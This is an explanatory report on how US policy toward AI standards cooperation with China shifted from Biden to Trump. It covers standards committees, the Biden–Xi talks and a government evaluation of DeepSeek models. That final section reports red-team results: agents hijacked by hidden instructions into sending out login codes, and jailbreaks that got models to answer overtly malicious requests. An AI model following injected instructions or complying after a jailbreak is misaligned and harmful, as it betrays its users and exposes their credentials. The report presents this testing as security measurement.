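# How US government positions on AI standards cooperation with China shifted from Biden to Trump

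## How AI standards are made, and US policy on them under Biden

AI standards are agreed written specifications for describing, building, testing or managing AI systems. American and Chinese experts write many of them in the same international committees, even though their governments compete over AI. In 2025 the Trump administration made it official policy to counter Chinese influence in standards bodies. Did the US government move from cooperating with China on AI standards to opposing it, or was there little cooperation on standards to begin with?

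The term "AI standards" can cover technical standards, evaluations and diplomatic commitments. A technical standard is a document that a recognised body adopts by consensus for repeated, usually voluntary use. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and auditors can certify a company against it. An evaluation is a structured test of a particular model. In late 2024, according to NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US Commerce Department's measurement agency), the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly evaluated a model that its developer had not yet released. A diplomatic commitment is a promise between governments, and it need not come with any specification or test. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons,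 a commitment that did not require a new technical standard.

The Biden administration cooperated with China in some of these ways but not others. It discussed AI risk with Beijing in Woodside, California, in Geneva and in Lima, but its testing network included only partner countries. American experts continued to serve on standards committees with Chinese experts, as they had since 2018.

### How a text becomes a standard

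The main international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), is a joint venture of two non-governmental federations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each member country belongs through one national standards body. The US member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, and China's is the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a state agency. China also has a domestic committee that mirrors SC 42, with its secretariat at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, as recorded in SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). In 2025, SC 42 had 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

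Under the joint ISO and IEC procedural rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a proposal for a new standard can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, a recognised liaison organisation or the federations' central management. The OECD, a liaison organisation, has got a project onto SC 42's programme. National proposals come from a private body in the United States and a state agency in China.

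Participating members vote on the proposal by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks, and each country has one vote. In a committee of SC 42's size, the project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least five of the approving members nominate experts to do the work. A "no" vote without a written justification does not count.

A working group then writes the draft. National bodies appoint its experts, but the rules require them to act in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. They may still have commercial interests, since companies often propose specifications that relate to their own products. Once a draft reaches the full committee, the chair judges whether there is consensus, meaning no sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. Holding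 the chair probably matters most at this stage, because the chair has no vote and must set national positions aside.

All of ISO's and IEC's national bodies, including those outside the committee, can vote on the resulting draft and again on the final text. Each time, the text needs two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. If all 49 of SC 42's participating members voted yes or no, 33 would have to vote yes. Neither the United States nor China can pass or block a text alone.

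The process is slow. SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management standard in October 2019 and approved the project for ISO/IEC 42001 a year later (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The standard came out in December 2023.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose voting members are governments. Companies can join as "Sector Members" and submit technical proposals, but they cannot vote. Governments rarely vote either. Campos (2022), in *Decision-making and collaboration in ITU-T*, described a recent formal vote as the first in more than 25 years, and added that companies' agreement matters when the text is technical. Most ITU standards go through a streamlined approval process, but texts with policy or regulatory implications must go through a more traditional one (ITU, 2023). During the Biden years, the ITU's AI work dealt mainly with AI in telecommunications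 networks, though its projects also included smart factories and customer-service systems.

Governments care about voluntary standards partly because of trade law. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* explains that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status. The agreement also encourages countries to use these standards in place of their own rules. A company whose methods already match the adopted standard has less to change when it enters a new market.

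Regulators can also give a voluntary standard legal weight. In the European Union, a firm that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law behind it. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) notes that the European committee writing such standards for the EU's AI Act adopts some ISO/IEC texts. More simply, any buyer, public or private, can make certification to ISO/IEC 42001 a condition of a contract. In July 2025, SC 42 published a standard for the auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

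### China in Biden's standards policy

The Biden administration set out its general position in May 2023, in the White House's *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023). AI was one of eight priority technologies. The White House wrote that "strategic competitors" were trying to tilt international standards work to serve their military-industrial policies and "autocratic objectives". It then named the People's Republic of China and listed several complaints:

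- Beijing uses foreign investment and economic pressure to win support for its proposals.
- It steers work towards the standards bodies where it has most influence.
- In some sectors it promotes standards of little technical merit, often through proxy companies, to lock in market dominance.

The White House offered little evidence for these serious charges. It cited no case or committee vote, and it introduced the first two complaints with the phrase "is seen as", without saying who saw it that way. Nothing in the passage is specific to AI, but it shows that the US government was already officially accusing China of corrupting standards bodies two years before Trump's AI Action Plan.

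The strategy sought to increase American participation in standards bodies. The White House worried that American companies were staying away from important committees, and it reported that US-held positions in ISO had fallen by 10 percent between 2016 and 2021. It promised more research money, faster visas for people attending standards meetings in the United States, and training for new standards specialists. It planned to coordinate with allies and "like-minded" partners through a US–EU information-sharing mechanism and a new International Standards Cooperation Network. Nextgov's *First National Standards Strategy Aims to Keep U.S. Competitive in Emerging Tech* (2023) reported that an official also spoke of benefits for "like-minded nations" and said that the government would not displace the private sector or dictate to it.

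The White House endorsed "broad and inclusive participation", provided participants respected the integrity and impartiality of the system. It did not propose excluding China or doing joint standards work with Beijing. Its position amounted to organising allies in advance and competing with China inside open institutions.

In his executive order on AI of October 2023, EO 14110, Biden called on the government to encourage safe and responsible AI practices in its dealings with other countries, "including our competitors". That phrase is the best evidence for the view that Biden wanted cooperation with China, but it is limited evidence for cooperation on standards, because governments can discuss safety without a standards committee. On standards, the order told the Commerce Department to draw up a plan for global engagement based on NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks and the May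 2023 strategy, so the complaints about China were part of the background to this work from the start.

NIST delivered the plan, numbered AI 100-5, in July 2024. The plan mainly covered which topics were ready for standardisation. NIST listed terminology, measurement methods and the labelling of AI-generated content among the urgent topics, and said that techniques for explaining a model's decisions needed much more basic research. It wanted standards work to be open, transparent and driven by consensus, with results that people everywhere would regard as neutral between nations. It preferred international standards to national or regional ones and recommended exchanges between experts from different countries.

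The plan mentions China once, in an appendix, where NIST observed that the United States relies much more than the European Union or China on industry and other interested parties to settle the technical content of standards. NIST added that governments with a larger role have more leverage to use standards as tools of competition and geopolitical influence. This is a much milder version of the White House's complaint, and it groups the EU with China. NIST asked US agencies to work out shared principles with "allies and partners", but did not tell them either to seek out Chinese counterparts or to avoid them.

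In April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, NIST reissued the plan that the Biden administration had commissioned. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) describes the changes as "minor editorial updates".

### A testing network without China

By mid-2024 SC 42 had produced many documents on concepts and governance but few on measurement. NIST counted 3 measurement-focused projects among the committee's 28 published projects and 4 among the 33 in progress. NIST also judged that some important kinds of testing, such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), might need further study before anyone could standardise them. The practical work of testing advanced models therefore fell to new government institutes.

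NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute, along with a consortium of outside organisations, to continue the work begun under EO 14110. The institute's job was to build the science behind safe AI, which in practice meant testing models and drafting guidance for developers. It did not adopt standards, but NIST expected the institute's work and standards development to inform each other. Under the 2024 plan, agencies were to bring standards into the institute's international partnerships.

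In November 2024 the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the members' first joint exercise, a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The members tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts when working from a supplied text. The US institute and the network have since changed their names.

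China was not a member of the network. ISO lets any national body join a subcommittee, but the network had no such rule, so its founders could choose its members. It would have been the obvious place for the United States to work with China on testing methods, but the Biden administration built it with partners and talked with China through a separate diplomatic channel.

### American and Chinese experts in the same committee

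SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. An American, Wael William Diab, chaired the committee, and ANSI ran its secretariat. An early membership list shows both ANSI and SAC among the first 22 participating members. This arrangement lasted throughout Biden's term. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, in November 2024 Americans served as chair and committee manager and led the working group on data, while Ning Sun of China led the working group on computational approaches. Another Chinese expert, Tangli Liu, had previously led that group, and a third, Wanzhong Ma, was project editor of the committee's overview of AI computing methods.

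The Chinese-led group's work includes measuring performance on AI tasks and the efficiency of model training, so a Chinese convenor oversees some of the committee's few measurement projects. The convenor, like the chair, must act in an international capacity and needs the group's consensus. Relations in the full committee also seem to have been workable. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) states that members at the October 2024 meeting in Versailles passed resolutions unanimously unless the record noted otherwise. The committee's 2025 plan, from Trump's first year back in office, lists the same chair and the same Chinese convenor.

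American and Chinese experts routinely worked together on AI standards, at a fairly senior level. It would be a stretch to call this a Biden policy of cooperation with China, because the committee predated the administration, a private body held the American seat, and federal agencies were one participant among many. But in 2022 the Commerce Department made it easier for American companies to keep taking part by revising its export-control rules to let them release certain technology and software in standards work. The change mattered most on committees that included firms on the department's trade blacklist, such as Huawei.

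## The Biden–Xi talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2024

The Biden administration opened a direct channel to Beijing on AI at a summit in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. Over the following year, the two governments held one meeting of officials on AI, in Geneva, and agreed on one shared sentence about nuclear weapons, in Lima. After each meeting they published separate readouts, or official summaries, which did not always match.

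### Woodside, November 2023

Han noted in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024) that two weeks before the summit, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding text on the risks of advanced AI from a meeting that Britain hosted. Beijing, like Washington, had therefore already agreed that governments should discuss these risks.

The economic setting was much less friendly. In August 2023 Biden signed an order restricting American investment in China's AI industry, and in October the Commerce Department tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) lists the investment order as part of the background to the talks. Washington wanted to discuss the safety of advanced AI with China while trying to limit China's access to the necessary hardware.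 China raised the restrictions at all three meetings.

Press reports had led people to expect more from Woodside than a promise to talk. Patrick, Magnier and Wang, in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, cited two sources who expected the presidents to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. The newsletter writer Bill Bishop, in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations; Xi speeches to PLA* (2023), correctly doubted this, writing that he "would be shocked" by a pledge. He had heard instead about a working group, which Beijing also wanted to use to complain about technology controls.

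The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has a single sentence on AI, in which the two presidents agreed to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer through government talks. The White House gave no date, agenda or list of participants for the talks. Biden told reporters that the two sides would "get our experts together" to discuss risk and safety, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023).

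The Chinese account is vaguer. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "government talks on AI" among areas for dialogue and cooperation, next to a working group on drugs, without reference to risk, safety or advanced systems. Xi described AI and climate change as areas of common interest. He also objected to American export controls, investment screening and sanctions, while Biden, in the American account, promised to keep advanced US technology from being used against US security. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the AI agreement a "modest deliverable", which seems fair, since the two sides only promised talks and described the subject differently.

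Neither readout mentions autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command. The nuclear issue was difficult even among friendlier governments. In February 2023 the United States had published a declaration on responsible military AI that included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions. It later removed that passage to avoid creating a "stumbling block" for other signatories, Breaking Defense reported. By the time of the summit, 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

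### Geneva, May 2024

Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), US officials told reporters beforehand to expect an exchange of views on technical risks but no particular deliverables. Han added that the two sides would discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety", and that officials expected no joint statement.

Two officials led the American delegation on May 14: Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their team came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the other side, as a translation of the Chinese readout by Geopolitechs records.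 The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the other Chinese bodies present:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and much of China's AI industry
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
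- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office

Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

The White House said in its statement that the two sides had a "candid and constructive" discussion of their approaches to AI safety and risk management. It said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not specify the misuse. CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reported that a US official had been a little more specific before the meeting, telling reporters that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

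The Chinese delegation stated a "solemn position" on US "restrictions and repression" in AI, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government republished. The delegation also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Each government left the other's complaint out of its own summary. According to the Chinese, both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities as well as risks and recommitted to what the presidents had agreed in California. The Americans affirmed the value of open lines of communication. The delegations issued no joint text and announced no date for another meeting.

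The two governments held no second round under Biden. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a "two year freeze" in direct talks on AI safety, which lasted until Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

### Why Geneva had no second round

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the discussion drifted from AI risks into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. They recommend that both countries send senior officials together with technical specialists.

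The published delegation lists support this only in part. Yang, who led the Chinese side, is a diplomat, but four of the bodies represented in the delegation deal with science, industry, planning or internet regulation. The American leaders were also policy officials, from the White House and the State Department. We cannot judge from a ministry's name how much its representative knew about AI, so MacCarthy and Schonander may still be right about the individual delegates, though they cite no participant. They also describe the meeting as focused on military AI, which is hard to reconcile with the official summaries and the absence of defence officials.

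Conflicting aims look like a better explanation than mismatched delegations. The United States wanted to talk about risk and had said in advance that its technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", as CNBC Africa reported. China most wanted to discuss those policies. Chinese engineers would presumably have had the same instructions as Chinese diplomats, and better-matched delegations would still have had to argue about chips or agree not to.

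The timing of the American election may also help explain why the talks did not resume in 2025. A week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, warned that a second Trump administration might suspend them. But Biden still had eight months in office after the meeting, when the talks could have continued.

The Geneva meeting probably helped produce the Lima statement six months later, but nobody has shown that the statement depended on it. The meeting's defenders say it laid groundwork, and AI Safety China credits it with producing the statement. The evidence for this is mostly the order of events, plus the White House's remark that the statement built on a "candid and constructive dialogue on AI". Other efforts could also have led to the statement. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026)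 recounts that experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been meeting unofficially since 2019 to discuss AI in national security. The United States had also been pressing for a nuclear statement outside the Geneva talks.

Another defence of the talks is that they can be useful even without concrete results. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that conversation helps Washington see where Chinese AI is going and where it is weak. Even by that standard, one meeting in a presidential term is still a poor result.

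### Lima, November 2024

The United States had sought a statement on AI and nuclear weapons since at least June 2023, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted a global accord that AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the loop, according to the Deccan Herald. On May 2, 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, the State Department arms control official Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to match a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made, according to The Japan Times (2024).

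When Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same words. The White House readout also included an affirmation that the two countries should address AI risks and improve AI safety, and a line about developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The first Chinese readout omitted both, but less than four hours later a ministry spokesperson published a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included them. The two governments' published texts on AI were much closer after Lima than after Woodside or Geneva.

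The sentence was new mainly for China, which had never made such a statement, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). At Sullivan's briefing, a reporter pointed out that China had refused weeks or months earlier to sign a text from Seoul ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Asked whether Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan replied only that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

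The statement covers the final decision to fire. A government that let software order a launch on its own would break that commitment. Sullivan did not think any government was about to do so, and he presented the principle as a starting point.

The Lima sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps before it. Suppose an AI system reads satellite and radar data and wrongly concludes that missiles are on their way, and a second system recommends a response. If a president with a few minutes to act accepts both conclusions, a human has still made the decision, so the Lima sentence would permit all of this. The sentence also does not cover conventional weapons, and the accompanying line on prudence in military AI sets no limit on them. The leaders did not provide any way for one country to check what the other had built into its command systems.

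The commitment that China had been asked to match is broader than what it accepted in Lima. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly covers early warning and advice, and "executing" covers what happens after the order. But Dean's summary in May 2024 was narrower and close to the Lima wording. Fox News quoted Dean as saying that the decision "would only be made by a human being".

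Some Chinese scholars want to go further. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has called for detailed rules on assessing and controlling the risks, and for bringing in the other nuclear powers. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. AI Safety China summarises the proposal.

Sullivan called the sentence an agreement, while MacCarthy and Schonander describe it as a mutual declaration. In their account, each government already thought the restraint was in its own interest, neither made its restraint conditional on the other's, and they needed to negotiate only the timing and setting. The wording fits their reading, since the leaders "affirmed" a need and promised no particular action. Sullivan also said that the outgoing team had no assurance that Trump would carry any of it forward.

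### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In Lima both governments also pointed to their support for each other's nonbinding resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on March 21 with China among 123 co-sponsors. China led the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted on July 1 with the United States among more than 140 sponsors.

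The American text dealt with making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". The Chinese text was mainly about helping poorer countries acquire AI through training, finance and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. It excluded military uses and called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". Straight after the vote, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used that passage to criticise a proposed US rule restricting investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. At the same press appearance, he thanked the United States for its help with the resolution.

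Bloomberg (2024) called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic" and the latest round in a "tug of war" over AI. That is a fair description, but co-sponsorship still had some significance. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution when it could have declined with little consequence.

### Were the talks about standards?

Some journalists at the time described the talks as partly about standards. Before the Geneva meeting, Keaten wrote in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024) that the envoys would discuss ways to set "shared standards" for managing the technology. Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) referred to talks on "safety and risk standards". Both articles seem to use "standards" to mean rules of conduct, not the kind of specification that a committee like SC 42 adopts.

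Before the meeting, the US official quoted by CNBC Africa told reporters that the talks were not about "any form of technical collaboration" or cooperating on frontier research. The White House did not mention standards in its statement after the meeting. Neither government listed its standards agency among the participants, although the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, sent officials.

The Chinese delegation brought up standards in Geneva. CGTN reported that it wanted a "global framework and standards for AI governance", with the UN as the main channel. This proposal for governments to set political rules fit poorly with the industry-led approach of Biden's standards strategy.

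The two governments had slightly more contact on evaluations. According to Keaten, US officials planned to describe the voluntary commitments they had obtained from AI companies and the safety tests they required. This was far short of joint testing, which the American and British institutes carried out later that year, and the United States went on to launch its testing network without China.

The strongest reason to count the Geneva talks as standards work is the plan to compare definitions of "risk" and "safety". NIST's 2024 plan listed terminology among its urgent topics, and SC 42 could have used even a short shared glossary, but the two delegations published nothing jointly.

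At the UN, the American-led resolution called for "internationally interoperable safeguards, practices and standards", as summarised by the South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries. By co-sponsoring it, China endorsed the general idea that AI standards should work across borders. The Chinese-led resolution does not mention standards, but at the press appearance in July, Ambassador Fu warned that American investment restrictions would "divide the world in terms of the standards".

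The two governments therefore agreed in 2024 that compatible standards were desirable, but they didn't start any joint work to write them. Experts from both countries continued to work on standards in SC 42, separately from the government talks.

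## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the DeepSeek evaluation

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked EO 14110, including Biden's instruction to promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors". The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a market shock, talk of a "Sputnik moment", and doubts about whether US export controls were working, since DeepSeek had suggested that it used a small fraction of the number of chips OpenAI used. Others claimed that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a charge that US officials made against several Chinese companies in 2026.

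In February the United States and Britain declined to sign the AI summit's closing statement in Paris, a statement that China signed. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation and against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. The statement was a diplomatic commitment, so the refusal did not change anything on standards committees. It did contrast with the year before, when the United States and China co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN.

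### A new mandate for the testing institute

According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The unit changed its name again after the administration adopted "super intelligence" (SI) as its name for all AI in September 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its current mandate. The unit still makes voluntary testing agreements with developers, and it focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of "adversaries", including checking for possible backdoors, and guards against foreign regulation of American technology.

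The unit is to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Lutnick's June 2025 announcement used the same phrase, with "AI" in place of "SI". Two months earlier, NIST had reissued the Biden-era plan that called for standards to be neutral between nations. The new goal is a clear change of tone, but the unit has little power to achieve it because ANSI holds the American seat on SC 42 and has only one vote there.

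The network of testing institutes that the Biden administration had launched with partner countries also dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. When NIST (2026) presented CAISI's focus areas to an advisory committee in March 2026, they included tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI".

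### The Action Plan's passage on China

The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. One of the seven headings in its part on diplomacy and security is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". That section, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three sentences and one recommendation.

The administration named six bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks or strategies: the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. It added "and others", which could include ISO and IEC, the parent organizations of SC 42. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, so the heading does not fit every body on the list.

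The administration complained that too many of these bodies' efforts had one of three faults:

- They advocated burdensome regulation.
- They advocated vague "codes of conduct" promoting cultural agendas at odds with American values.
- Chinese companies had influenced them in an attempt to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Only the complaint about surveillance standards concerns China. The remark about codes of conduct presumably refers to texts such as the G7's 2023 code for AI developers, which the Biden administration had supported.

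Under the recommendation, the State and Commerce Departments should use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". It includes no instruction to leave any body, oppose Chinese proposals as such, or keep American experts off committees with Chinese members, and it sets no budget or deadline. Biden's 2023 standards strategy contained a longer list of accusations against China and more detailed plans for outcompeting it.

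Other parts of the plan may matter more for standards. The Commerce Department is to support exports of the "full AI technology stack", defined as hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". A country that buys the full stack may end up following American specifications regardless of what an international committee adopts. The administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework, which Biden had made a basis for the agency's international standards work.

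### Chinese firms and surveillance standards

The complaint about Chinese companies has a factual basis. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and surveillance of cities and vehicles. It also reported that many developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy. A company has an advantage in those markets if it writes a standard that its own cameras already meet.

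The administration accused the companies only of "attempting to shape" standards. The reporting supports that accusation but doesn't show that Chinese firms control the ITU, where companies have no vote. American companies could have submitted competing drafts, which was roughly the remedy Biden's strategy proposed. The reported proposals also predate both the Biden administration and the current wave of AI models, and the Action Plan names no later case.

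Three days after the US Action Plan was released, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. It called for dialogue between national standards bodies and faster work on technical standards for safety, industry and ethics. Both would go through the ITU, ISO and IEC, with attention to industry's role and to interoperability. Much of this would fit in NIST's 2024 plan. The governments differed more over who should lead. China wanted a central role for the UN, and Li proposed a new world AI cooperation organisation, while Washington wanted an alliance built on American products. Neither country's action plan proposed joint US-China standards work.

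### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

The Action Plan contains two instructions for testing Chinese AI. In a section on free speech, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and alignment with Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". In a section on national security, it told CAISI to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, their security flaws and the state of international competition.

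CAISI answered both on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called the evaluation the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models.

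*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights instead of using the company's own service. The results therefore apply to businesses that host the models themselves, and don't show how DeepSeek's app behaves or what the company does with its users' data.

**Capability.** NIST reported that the best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. Scores for the same models in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later test of another Chinese model, show that this is a relative figure and a minimum. They give the percentage of tasks each model solved:

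| Benchmark | Subject | Best US model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, many languages | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
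| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The American lead was about 22% on software and over 80% on the two cyber benchmarks, but only about 1% on MMLU-Pro. But DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only US model in the test with downloadable weights, on six of the eight benchmarks. Security aside, a company choosing between these two models to run on its own servers would have had good reason to pick DeepSeek V3.1 for anything except cyber work.

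GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. This figure measures the cost of completing tasks, so a model with a lower list price can still cost more if it needs more tokens or attempts. The result is specific to this pair of models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI acknowledged limits to the comparison.

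An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. Hijacking an agent means hiding instructions in the material it reads so that it abandons the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow such instructions, partly because the US rates were low. In one test that Ticong describes, a DeepSeek model tried to send out login codes 37% of the time, against 4% for US models. The tests took place in a simulated environment and measured how vulnerable the models were to an outside attacker, so the results are not evidence that DeepSeek planted anything.

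A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. These rates don't measure how much harm the answers would enable, which also depends on their accuracy and on what an attacker could find elsewhere.

DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the US models did. The test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. The rates were fairly low. Ticong reports that V3.1 matched such narratives in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English answers, the latter roughly double the 2 to 3% rate for US models.

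Downloads of DeepSeek models rose nearly 1,000% from January 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use, because a model downloaded once may serve millions of people or never be run. January, when R1 came out, is also a low starting point. CAISI's later figures for Kimi K2 Thinking imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

### Lutnick's account and the critics

Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The word "adversary" came from the Action Plan, so the political framing predated any result. His summary fits the cyber scores but not the knowledge scores. He also concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", although CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models. Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report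 would help pass a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. It also quoted the consultant Divyansh Kaushik, who compared Chinese models in general to "Huawei on steroids".

Eric Hartford, who makes open-weight models, objected to this kind of language in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, writing that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data exfiltration. NIST did not claim in its announcement to have found any, and a model that strangers can easily hijack is a risk to the company using it, whatever its developer intended. But CAISI's tasks under the Action Plan included looking into possible backdoors, and readers who knew only Lutnick's remarks could easily have assumed that it had found some. Hartford is right about the framing, but his objection does not invalidate the security measurements.

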